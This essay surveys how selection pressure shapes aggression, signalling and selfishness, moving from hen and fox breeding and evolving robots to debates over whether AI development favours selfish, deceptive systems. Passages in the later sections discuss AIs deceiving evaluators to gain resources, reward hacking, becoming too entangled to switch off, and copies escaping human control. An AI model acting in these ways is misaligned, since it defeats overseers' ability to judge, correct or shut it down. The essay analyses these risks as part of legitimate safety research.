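The experiment is better known in a more dramatic version. In Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), the biologist David Sloan Wilson describes two parallel lines, one bred from the best cages and the other from the most productive hen in each cage. In Wilson's account, the second line produced a strain of "psychopaths" within several generations, and only three of nine hens were left alive in the cage he describes. Muir, whom Wilson was interviewing, replied that he had expected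 the results. But the published summaries of the hen experiment mention only the unselected strain and the commercial one, not a line bred from each cage's top hen, so the evidence that choosing the best individuals favours bullies has to come from other work.

### Why the best layer can be a bad parent

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain how it could happen. A hen's genes have a direct effect, D, on her own output and a social effect, S, on the output of each cage mate. In a cage of n hens, her genes therefore change total output by

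D + (n − 1)S.

Suppose a hen lays 20 extra eggs a year because she drives others away from the feeder, and each of her eight cage mates lays 5 fewer as a result. She has the best record in the cage, but the cage produces 20 fewer eggs overall. If a breeder chooses her and fills a cage with hens like her, each hen gains 20 eggs by bullying the others and loses 40 because the other eight bully her. A breeder who compares whole cages would reject these hens.

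Choosing the best individuals doesn't always backfire. When cage mates are unrelated, the next generation's average output moves in the direction of

Var(D) + (n − 1) × Cov(D, S).

The first term, the variance of the direct effects, is always positive. The covariance is negative if genes that help a hen tend to harm her neighbours. If it is negative enough, the next generation does worse. Ellen and colleagues report a negative covariance for survival in crossbred hens but a positive one in the purebred hens they used for comparison. Mink that bit more were also bitten more, so biting brought no advantage.

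From measurements on the crossbred hens, they predicted how many days of survival one generation of selection would add or remove.

| Cage mates | Breeding from the best individuals | Breeding from the best cages |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −8.1 | +10.5 |
| Half-sisters | 0 | +17.5 |
| Full sisters | +8.1 | +24.1 |

Housing relatives together improves the result even when the breeder selects hens only on their individual records. A bully caged with her sisters lives among birds that carry many of the same genes, so her own record partly reflects the harm those genes do. Muir points out in the interview that individual selection and group selection are the same thing in a cage of clones.

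Muir tested the argument in Japanese quail that he selected for body weight in groups of 16. When he chose parents by the estimated effect of their genes on their own growth alone, the birds were no heavier after six generations, and more of them died. When he also counted the estimated effect on companions, the birds grew heavier and deaths fell slightly. In a later quail experiment, Muir and colleagues ignored social effects when choosing parents and varied only whether birds lived with relatives or strangers. Birds kept with relatives gained 1.30 grams per round of breeding, compared with 0.13 grams for birds kept with strangers, and their death rate was 6.6%, compared with 8.5%. These results support the logic of Wilson's story, but the harm was much milder than in the story, where only three birds in the cage survived.

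Group selection has not always worked as well as it did for Muir. Ellen and colleagues describe a commercial breeding company that spent six generations selecting individually housed hens based on how long their caged relatives survived. In the three generations that could be compared, hens bred for high survival outlived hens bred for low survival by 26 to 29 days, but the high-survival hens' advantage over unselected hens was +13, −12 and +19 days. Selection was weak because the breeders had to pair birds before they knew much about survival. Deaths from cannibalism also vary a lot with lighting and crowding. The high-survival hens were less fearful than the original line and had different serotonin levels, although the breeders had selected for neither trait.

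A peaceful strain can also be vulnerable. Muir recalls that a pig company bred calmer pigs by group selection, but other pigs beat them up when the two were mixed, and the company's new owners got rid of them as "a bunch of pacifists". This is only an anecdote, but it matches the hawk-dove model.

### Foxes selected for tameness

Muir selected for eggs and survival, and behaviour changed too. Breeders can also select for behaviour directly. The most famous attempt, with silver foxes, began in the Soviet Union in 1959. Dugatkin (2018) recounts in *The silver fox domestication experiment* that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to watch domestication happen. His student Lyudmila Trut later led the work for decades. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, the team started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms.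 In each generation it bred from only about 5% of males and 20% of females, choosing foxes that responded to a person in a friendly way, for example by whining and wagging their tails. This produced a population of docile foxes.

The foxes faced severe competition, since about 19 in 20 males left no offspring in the selected line. The competition didn't make them aggressive, because the researchers ranked them on friendliness to people, and a fox would not have improved its rank by attacking another.

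Much of the experiment's fame comes from changes that Belyaev's team did not select for. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations some foxes had white spots, floppy ears and curly tails, which are common in domestic animals. It also mentions a similar experiment with wild-caught rats, where selection for tameness again changed other behaviour and physiology. Biologists call the set of traits common in domestic animals the domestication syndrome, and many took the foxes as proof that selecting for tameness alone produces the rest. Whether selection for one trait reliably produces others matters here because Ngo's conjecture about competitive training also concerns unintended traits.

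Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) dispute that reading in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They used historical records and genetic analysis to trace the foxes to eastern Canada, where records of captive-bred foxes go back to 1896 (Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Missing history of a modern domesticate*). The founders therefore came from stock that people had been breeding for decades before Belyaev began. Lord and colleagues also argue that there is little proof that domestic species share a set of physical traits. It is also uncertain which changes in the foxes were unselected. *The domestication of the larynx* lists tail-wagging as one of them, but it was among the friendly behaviours the team was selecting for.

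Other researchers defended the syndrome. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the criticism about the foxes' origins but argues that Lord and colleagues defined a domestication trait too narrowly. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that the syndrome exists but rejects tameness as its cause. The dispute doesn't affect the main result, that the foxes became tame, but it weakens the claim that selecting for one kind of behaviour changes an animal's other traits in a predictable way.

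### Robots that could reveal where the food was

Hens and foxes already had instincts for pecking, fear and dominance. Selection made these instincts stronger or weaker, so neither experiment can show that competition creates aggression where there was none. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* by starting with robots that did nothing useful.

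Ten simulated robots searched an arena three metres square that contained a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for every twentieth at the poison. Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light didn't directly lower a robot's score, but only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that lit up while feeding could therefore help others but lose points it would otherwise have gained.

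A small neural network controlled each robot, and an artificial genome set the strengths of the network's 30 connections. These strengths were random in the first generation. After every ten one-minute trials, the researchers selected 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents, and recombined and mutated their genomes to make the next generation. They varied two things:

- whether the ten robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated
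- whether they chose the 200 best robots or every robot from the 20 best colonies

The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations each. To measure the effect of communication, they also evolved robots whose blue lights did not work. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) gives the size of the effect.

| Robots in a colony | What the researchers selected | Change in score from being able to signal |
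|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | +14.1% |
| Identical | Individuals | +16.7% |
| Unrelated | Colonies | +7.1% |
| Unrelated | Individuals | −4.7% |

Useful signals evolved in the first three conditions. When the robots were identical and the researchers selected whole colonies, robots in 12 of the 20 populations lit up near food and approached blue light. Robots in the other eight lit up near poison, and in seven of these populations they avoided blue light. Signalling near food earned a higher average score, 260 compared with 197. But no population in this condition switched systems in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signals would have misled companions that still responded to the old ones. The outcome depended partly on where the population started, as in the hawk-dove game with retaliators.

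With the blue lights disabled, unrelated robots selected as whole colonies were worse at finding food than robots in any other condition. This method of selection keeps a colony's worst members along with its best, which makes it harder to improve each robot's skill.

### Secrecy among unrelated robots

In the fourth condition, where unrelated robots competed as individuals, robots in all 20 populations tended to light up away from the food. Yet in 17 of these populations, robots still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues called the signalling deceptive, but it was unclear why robots would keep following a misleading light.

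Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, found the reason by forcing robots to flash at random. As the robots got better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, so more blue light came from there, and robots evolved to follow the light. When the researchers let the flashing evolve too, the light's usefulness as a guide to food peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply until generation 46. From about generation 52, the robots were less likely to light up near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food.

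The robots never completely stopped lighting up near food. As blue light became a less reliable sign of food, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up while feeding attracted fewer rivals. This weakened selection for hiding the food. The population settled into a mixture in which 11.2% of robots still lit up more than half the time they were at the food. Lowering the mutation rate a hundredfold reduced lighting near food by a third, but it didn't make blue light any less informative, because the robots had also become better at staying near the food.

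These details make "deceptive" too strong a word for most of what happened, because robots mostly withheld information and did not plant false beliefs. So many robots gathered at the food that blue light remained a weak clue to its location, and robots slightly attracted to the light scored best. Mitri attributes the lower average score to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to light, which scored almost nothing. But their low scores would reduce the average by only about 2.3%, roughly half of the 4.7% loss. Misleading light may account for some of the rest.

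Mitri also tested intermediate degrees of relatedness, using groups of eight robots at five levels from unrelated to identical. She selected the best individuals each time and ran each level 20 times. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably blue light indicated the direction of the food (a rank correlation of 0.59), and the better the robots scored (0.76). When Mitri made robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on their scores, so the benefit came from communication. The total amount of flashing did not differ significantly between the five levels.

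### Who competes with whom

In Floreano and colleagues' experiment, a fifth of the robots became parents in all four conditions, so competition was equally severe in each. Only the robots' companions and the unit of selection changed, and this was enough to replace useful signals with secrecy. Muir's team got a similar result with quail by changing only the birds' companions. Competition as such does not predict whether agents will be aggressive or honest. It matters which agents the trainer compares, and whether an agent that harms or misleads a companion also reduces its own chances of being selected, or those of its genes.

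Kinship alone does not make agents share information. The identical robots could all score well together, apart from some crowding at the food. In self-play an agent also meets copies of itself, but in a zero-sum game one copy gains only what the other loses, so neither has a reason to inform the other.

The robot experiments are weaker evidence on whether such behaviour is a strategy or a drive. The robots' networks connected sensors directly to wheels and light, and their only memory was a fading trace of recent contact with food or poison. A network like this can't represent what another robot believes, so "honest" and "secretive" describe the effects of its signals, not its motives. It also can't detect whether its companions are relatives or whether there is room for all of them to eat, so a robot from a secretive population would probably keep its light off even at a food source with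 space for everyone. A more capable agent could detect these conditions and might stop hiding the food once it had nothing to gain.

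## Whether AI development resembles natural selection

AI companies choose which models to develop further, much as breeders choose animals, but they also compete for customers. If that competition influences their choices more than their own preferences do, AI development might favour the traits that natural selection favours in wild animals, even if no developer wants them.

### Hendrycks's argument

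The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that it will in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. A population that meets all three evolves by natural selection:

- variation: individuals differ in their traits
- retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones
- differential fitness: some variants spread more than others

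The conditions for natural selection don't include genes or even reproduction. Hendrycks thinks AI agents will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. He expects new agents to resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and imitate their competitors. Microsoft, for example, replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. He also expects some agents to spread more than others because more people adopt them.

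Hendrycks next argues that the agents that spread will be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males care for every cub would soon disappear, since its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

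He imagines companies giving AI agents open-ended goals with limits. An agent whose only limit is to avoid getting caught has more options than one that must never break the law, so it does better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. Rival companies then copy it or lose business. Agents can also spread by seeming useful when they aren't, or by becoming so entangled in a firm's operations that nobody dares switch them off.

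Evolution also produces altruism, but Hendrycks doubts that it would protect people from AIs. Animals return favours when they expect to benefit, and highly capable AIs might have little to gain from humans. Kinship and group loyalty would make AIs favour one another. An intelligent AI might discover moral truths, but people could rely on this only if such truths exist and are good for humans, and the AI acts on them.

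Hendrycks concludes that natural selection among AIs is certain and that only its intensity is in doubt. But Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own examples include car designs, musical genres and legal systems, which do not seek power. He correctly points out that these are not agents, but that means the conditions alone don't predict selfishness. They imply only that successful variants spread. Whether selection favors selfish AIs depends on what makes an AI successful.

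His historical evidence is that developers moved from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that they largely can't interpret. This is evidence that competition made developers give up transparency for performance, but not that the programs became more selfish.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, had argued the opposite in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). In their view, intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. People associate it with dominance because clever primates used it to rise in their groups and have more offspring. They concluded that AI systems, having no such history, never needed a survival instinct and will serve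 whatever goals people give them.

Their example is the Asian elephant. Females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Males and females of one species presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so the example supports the claim that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal domineering. But it also fits Ngo's conjecture about competition, since the males compete for mates. The argument is therefore more reassuring about an AI trained to answer questions than about one trained to defeat rivals.

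Evolution is also not the only possible source of a drive. Instrumental convergence gives agents with many different goals a reason to seek power, and the maze agent that hoarded keys did not evolve. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same in every context, with the narrow, context-dependent goals of programs. He thinks no existing AI system has drives like those of evolved creatures. The maze agent had no sense of self or wish to survive, but it did keep collecting keys in settings where they were no longer useful.

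### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most typical Darwinian cases, individuals inherit from one or two parents, variations are mostly small and nobody plans the result. AI engineers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from many older systems at once. Most importantly, they choose what to keep and can foresee some of the consequences.

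Dogs vary, they inherit traits and some leave more offspring than others, so they meet all three conditions. But breeders have often destroyed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw.

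Hendrycks had anticipated the distinction between natural and artificial selection and thought it unhelpful. In his view, developers under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices only reflect that pressure. Boudry and Friederich reply that he switches definitions. They say he uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes dog breeding, to show that AIs will evolve, but then predicts selfishness from what blind selection does in the wild.

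They also deny that fierce competition between companies must produce ruthless products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. If customers want docile AI, fierce competition could eliminate other kinds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive and sycophantic (too ready to flatter users and agree with them).

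Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that breeders produced tame animals without understanding heredity. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of their reproduction.

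They also concede to Hendrycks that AIs would be likely to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power over many generations. They call this "going feral", by analogy with domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild.

In 2026, researchers disagreed about how close AI is to that point. In the journal PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes current AI development methods as breeding because people define the benchmarks and control each round of reproduction.

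Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't use the distinction between controlled and uncontrolled evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Such thresholds matter because control over reproduction can be partial, as it is with cats. If developers delete most unauthorised copies of an AI but miss a few, the surviving copies will tend to be the hardest to find.

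### When the breeder measures the wrong thing

The domestication argument assumes that breeders get roughly what they want, but they can select only for what they measure. A farmer who keeps the hens that lay the most eggs may, under some conditions, be choosing hens that bully their neighbours. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. After it rescued several more, people discovered that it was pushing children in. He also describes an AI agent whose designers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle the same three targets indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored more than agents that followed the course.

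The dog and the boat each learned what their rewards actually encouraged rather than what people intended, and neither learned to dominate anyone. A faulty measure therefore favours whatever raises the score, which isn't necessarily power-seeking but can include deception when the score comes from human judgement.

The comparison with airlines is weakest here because everyone notices a plane crash, but a user who believes a false answer doesn't know anything has gone wrong. Hendrycks points out that trainers who reward answers they think are true will also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Ely and Szentes reached a related conclusion with their economic model, in which buyers with slightly imperfect information fail to stop small harmful changes from spreading.

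Boudry and Friederich discuss an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders. They object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a reasonable reply to stories about a scheming AI, but it doesn't cover the simpler kind of deception in which an AI learns, without any hidden motive, that pleasing falsehoods earn approval.

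*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who give extra resources to the AIs whose behaviour they favour. In the model, behaving well towards people slows an AI's own reproduction, so selection favours any good behaviour only if people direct their rewards accurately enough.

A simple calculation shows why such a threshold can exist. Suppose behaving well uses 1 unit of an AI's resources, and people give 5 units to each AI they believe behaves well. If they judge correctly 55% of the time, they reward 55% of well-behaved AIs and 45% of the others. Good behaviour then brings in an extra 0.5 units on average, which is less than the 1 unit it uses. If people judge correctly 65% of the time, it brings in an extra 1.5 units, so it spreads.

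Competitive training may cause trouble even when developers accurately measure what they are selecting for. When developers train agents to defeat each other, they fully control which agents they keep, so the agents are domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. But this control makes agents docile only if developers select for docility, and here they select for victory, as breeders of fighting dogs did. Boudry and Friederich mention that some of those breeds can endanger people, sometimes including their owners.

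### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

This debate is mostly about which models people keep and copy, but training itself works differently. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers such as the strengths of its connections. Most modern training uses gradient descent, which estimates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would improve the network's score. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the better direction, and repeats this process many thousands or millions of times.

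The light-signalling robots evolved without gradient descent, and a robot's score didn't show which of its 30 connections had helped it. Gradient descent would have computed a separate correction for each connection at every step, as it does for each parameter in a billion-parameter network.

Reinforcement learning provides less precise feedback, because the only reward may be a win or a loss at the end of a long game. The algorithm may then make all the winner's moves slightly more likely, including the bad ones, and rely on many games to average out the mistakes. Variation comes mainly from randomness in the agent's choice of actions.

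| | Natural selection | Gradient descent in reinforcement learning | Developers choosing between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, through mutation and recombination | The actions an agent tries | Designs, data and training methods |
| What lasts | The genes of animals that reproduce | One set of parameters, revised at every step | Models that developers keep or copy |
| Feedback at each step | How many offspring survive | An estimated correction for every parameter | Test results, sales and users' opinions |
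| What follows failure | Few or no descendants | A change to the agent's parameters | Retraining or withdrawal |

The last row matters most for the survival instinct. An animal that dies before breeding leaves no descendants, so evolution strongly favours traits that keep animals alive until they breed. When an agent dies in a game, it loses some reward, and training adjusts its parameters and starts another game. Gradient descent favours staying alive only as far as this increases reward. If designers rewarded an agent for sacrificing itself, training would push it to do so. Zador and LeCun were therefore right that an AI need not acquire the survival instinct that evolution gives animals.

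The two processes are much more alike in how they treat aggression that pays. In the hawk-dove game, let p be the share of hawks. In each generation, natural selection changes p by

p(1 − p) × (hawks' fitness − doves' fitness) / average fitness.

Now replace the population with one learning agent that plays hawk with probability p. Its parameter is θ, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so raising θ makes the agent more aggressive. Against a given opponent, the slope of its expected reward with respect to θ is

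p(1 − p) × (reward for playing hawk − reward for playing dove).

Both formulas raise p when hawks do better and lower it when doves do, though at different speeds. With the values used earlier, the animals settle at 60% hawks. An agent that learns in small enough steps against a copy of itself also settles on playing hawk 60% of the time, so replacing natural selection with gradient descent doesn't remove the incentive to fight.

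Gradient descent may change whether the behaviour becomes a drive. Because it adjusts every parameter, it can train an agent to fight in one situation and hold back in another without needing a chance mutation. But it can correct only mistakes that reduce the agent's reward in training. The key-hoarding agent also learned by gradient descent, and it learned to hoard keys because hoarding had rarely reduced its reward in the mazes where it trained.

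Agents in self-play usually compete for reward, not survival. Training corrects the loser and lets it play again. Maynard Smith and Price found that restraint could succeed under this condition. Some developers, however, train many agents at once and replace the weakest with altered copies of the best. Those agents compete for survival while also learning through gradient descent.

### AIs that design their successors

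AI systems increasingly help design the next generation of AI. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026), a neuroscientist at University College London, models what could happen if each system designed its own successors. The usual mathematics of evolution assumes small, random mutations that later mutations can roughly undo. Harris assumes instead that an AI could design a successor with little resemblance to itself. He therefore represents the possible programs as a tree that branches forever and never returns to an earlier point.

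Each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors. Humans don't control these probabilities, but they do control each program's fitness, which is how much computing power they give its descendants. They might base this on how well the program does some task or on their impression of the program.

According to a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a biological population never falls if there is no mutation. In each generation, it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. If half a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. Harris shows that nothing similar holds for self-designing AI in general. A program could design a worse successor, which could design an even worse one, and fitness could fall towards zero.

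A program's long-term success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, the first line is larger, by 3 to 2. After two generations, the second line is larger, by 4 to 3, and after ten, by 1,024 to 3. Harris measures long-term success with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a line grows per generation in the long run.

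Harris then adds a condition he calls η-locking, which requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself that has the same fitness and only ever produces more locked copies. Good designs can then never disappear through bad redesign. Harris proves that if the fitness programs can reach also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches that limit and almost the whole population ends up close to it. For example, a locked line with a fitness of 1.9 eventually outnumbers any line that grows by a factor of only 1.8 per generation, however far ahead the slower line was at first.

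High fitness is good for people only if it reflects what they value. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. The two parts are inherited independently, so a deceptive AI is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Both parts approach their maximum under η-locking and limited fitness.

If fitness is the sum of two independent parts, it is greatest when each part is greatest. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. The most capable honest programs have a fitness of 10, while equally capable programs that are also as deceptive as possible have a fitness of 13. If two such lines start out equal in size, the deceptive one is about 14 times as large after ten generations.

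Harris's proof assumes, but doesn't show, that deception increases a program's fitness under selection. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and gave them fewer resources, honesty would contribute more to fitness than deception, and the same theorem would predict honest programs. The result also depends on capability and deception being independent. A more capable AI might deceive better, which would strengthen the effect, or deception might take effort away from the AI's task.

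Harris calls the model extremely simplified. The AIs in it don't communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to one another. They can't adapt to people's behaviour or to the rest of the population, merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems. Humans also keep control of computing power throughout, so the model doesn't cover AIs that escape human control. Even a population with nearly perfect average fitness might not be safe if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

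Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. An AI would then gain nothing by charming its evaluators. He accepts that it could still exploit flaws in the test, as the racing boat did even though its score was objective. Objective scoring also doesn't discourage AIs from deceiving each other. Poker, for example, has an objective winner, but good players win partly by bluffing.

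## Learning agents competing for scarce resources

The formula for an agent learning the hawk-dove game predicts that training will make it fight more whenever fighting earns more reward. That agent can fight just by choosing "hawk." In a more complex environment, an agent must first learn to find a rival, face it and hit it, and it might never discover that this is worth the effort. Two years before the paper on autocurricula, Joel Leibo and other researchers at DeepMind tested whether agents that started without these skills and got no reward for violence would still learn to attack each other.

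### Apples and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two agents in a game called Gathering. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects on a small grid, and the apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a fixed time. Removal doesn't change either agent's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

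Each game lasted 1,000 steps. At each step, an agent saw the area around and ahead of it and chose one of eight actions: moving in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, or standing still. Its neural network, which by default had two hidden layers of 32 units, estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acted at random to discover new possibilities. Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of its surroundings, without reasoning about what the other might be learning.

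The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, they measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often an agent fired, the rate almost always rose.

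An example with invented numbers shows why both variables matter. Suppose an agent can pick at most 10 apples in 100 steps, and needs 20 steps to chase its rival and hit it twice, which removes the rival for 100 steps.

| Apples that grow in 100 steps | Each agent's share | Harvest of an agent alone | Gain from removing the rival | Loss from the chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
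| 18 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Attacking is worthwhile only when 10 apples grow. Even then, if a hit removed the rival for 20 steps instead of 100, the attacker's gain would shrink to 1 apple, which is no more than it loses during the chase.

The researchers also matched aggressive policies, trained with scarce apples and long removals, against peaceful ones, trained with plentiful apples and short removals. When the resulting scores formed a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent scored higher by being aggressive whatever its rival did, but two peaceful agents scored higher than two aggressive ones. Against a peaceful rival, an aggressive agent could take all the apples. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which an agent that never fired at an aggressive rival did not get.

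Unlike hens, these networks had no instinct to attack. Gathering therefore shows that competition can produce aggression in agents rewarded only for apples, if the designers give them a weapon.

### Wolves and larger networks

In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The uncooperative policy is to hunt alone. Wolves captured the prey together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the radius was wider. Some pairs met first and then hunted side by side. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it.

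Leibo and his co-authors then changed the agents instead of the environment, with these results:

| Change to the agent | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| It gives future rewards more weight | More firing | More hunting alone |
| It learns from a larger store of recent experience | Less firing | Less hunting alone |
| It has a larger network | More firing | Less hunting alone |

The first result makes sense in Gathering because firing brings no immediate reward, only the chance to pick apples later without interference. With the researchers' default discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 50 steps away is worth about 0.6 of an apple now. With a factor of 0.9, it would be worth about 0.005, and an agent would have almost no reason to attack. But when apples were very abundant, even agents that gave the future more weight did not learn to attack, because no agent could pick apples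 as fast as they grew back.

A larger store of experience gave each agent more examples of how the other agent behaved. The researchers think this helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim in Gathering, and helped the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack.

Only the size of the network had opposite effects in the two games. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers think this is because the harder skill in each game needs a larger network. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it must track and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is the simple policy, while hunting together requires each wolf to take account of the other.

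On this account, a larger network can learn a more complicated policy but has no stronger drive toward conflict. The explanation fits both games, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results and did not test it separately. One test would be to make the beam much easier to aim. If the explanation is right, small networks should then be nearly as aggressive as large ones.

### How the result became a story about intelligence

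*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's public announcement of the work, reported the effect of network size in both games. It concluded that a greater capacity for complex strategies "may yield either more or less cooperation", depending on the situation.

Several news reports said that larger networks were more aggressive but left out that they also cooperated more in Wolfpack. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* explained the cooperation only by the rewards on offer. ScienceAlert also described Wolfpack without this finding, and wrongly wrote that aggression "set in" only when the team tested more complex agents. DeepMind's graph shows that small networks also became more aggressive as apples grew scarcer, although large ones fired more at every level of scarcity.

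IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'* reported that smarter agents were more likely to cooperate, but left out that they were more aggressive in Gathering. New Equipment Digest's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* reported both results.

Neither half of the result supports a general claim about intelligence, because the researchers compared only two sizes of simple network in two games. With different games, larger networks could have looked consistently aggressive or consistently cooperative.

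*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) examines a different problem, in which AI agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. Here too, sophistication could help or harm, depending on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. When capacity was scarce, using a variety of language models and letting agents learn individually made dangerous overloads more likely. An overload is a failure to coordinate, though, and involves no attack on anyone.

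The DeepMind experiment helps show when competition leads to aggression, even if it reveals little about motives. Every agent in Gathering could fire lasers, but agents with plenty of apples did so less. Some commentators saw no wider meaning in the experiment. Loukides (2017), a vice president at the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, argued that we learn "nothing at all" from it, because it is no surprise that an AI fires lasers in a game that allows it. He was right that the designers had made violence possible, but that alone does not explain why agents fired less when apples were plentiful.

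### Driving others off the commons

Apples in Gathering grow back no matter how many the agents take. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made regrowth depend on how many apples are left nearby. An apple has a 10% chance per step of growing back if more than four others are nearby, 5% with three or four, and 1% with one or two. If agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there again until the next game. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

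A single agent learned to harvest without exhausting the supply. Groups of agents went through three phases:

- For about 900 games, apples were plentiful. Agents found no benefit in firing and quickly learned not to do it.
- As they became better at harvesting, they stripped the map early in each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.
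- From about the 1,500th game, they began to shoot each other over the last few apples. They then learned to fire when apples were less and less scarce, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The harvest recovered because agents removed from the game couldn't pick apples. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents depleted the supply much more. Aggression therefore made the group better off than unrestrained harvesting did, but the average score was highest with a mixture of behaviour, in which seven of the players did not use the beam. Late in training, however, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, whatever the others did.

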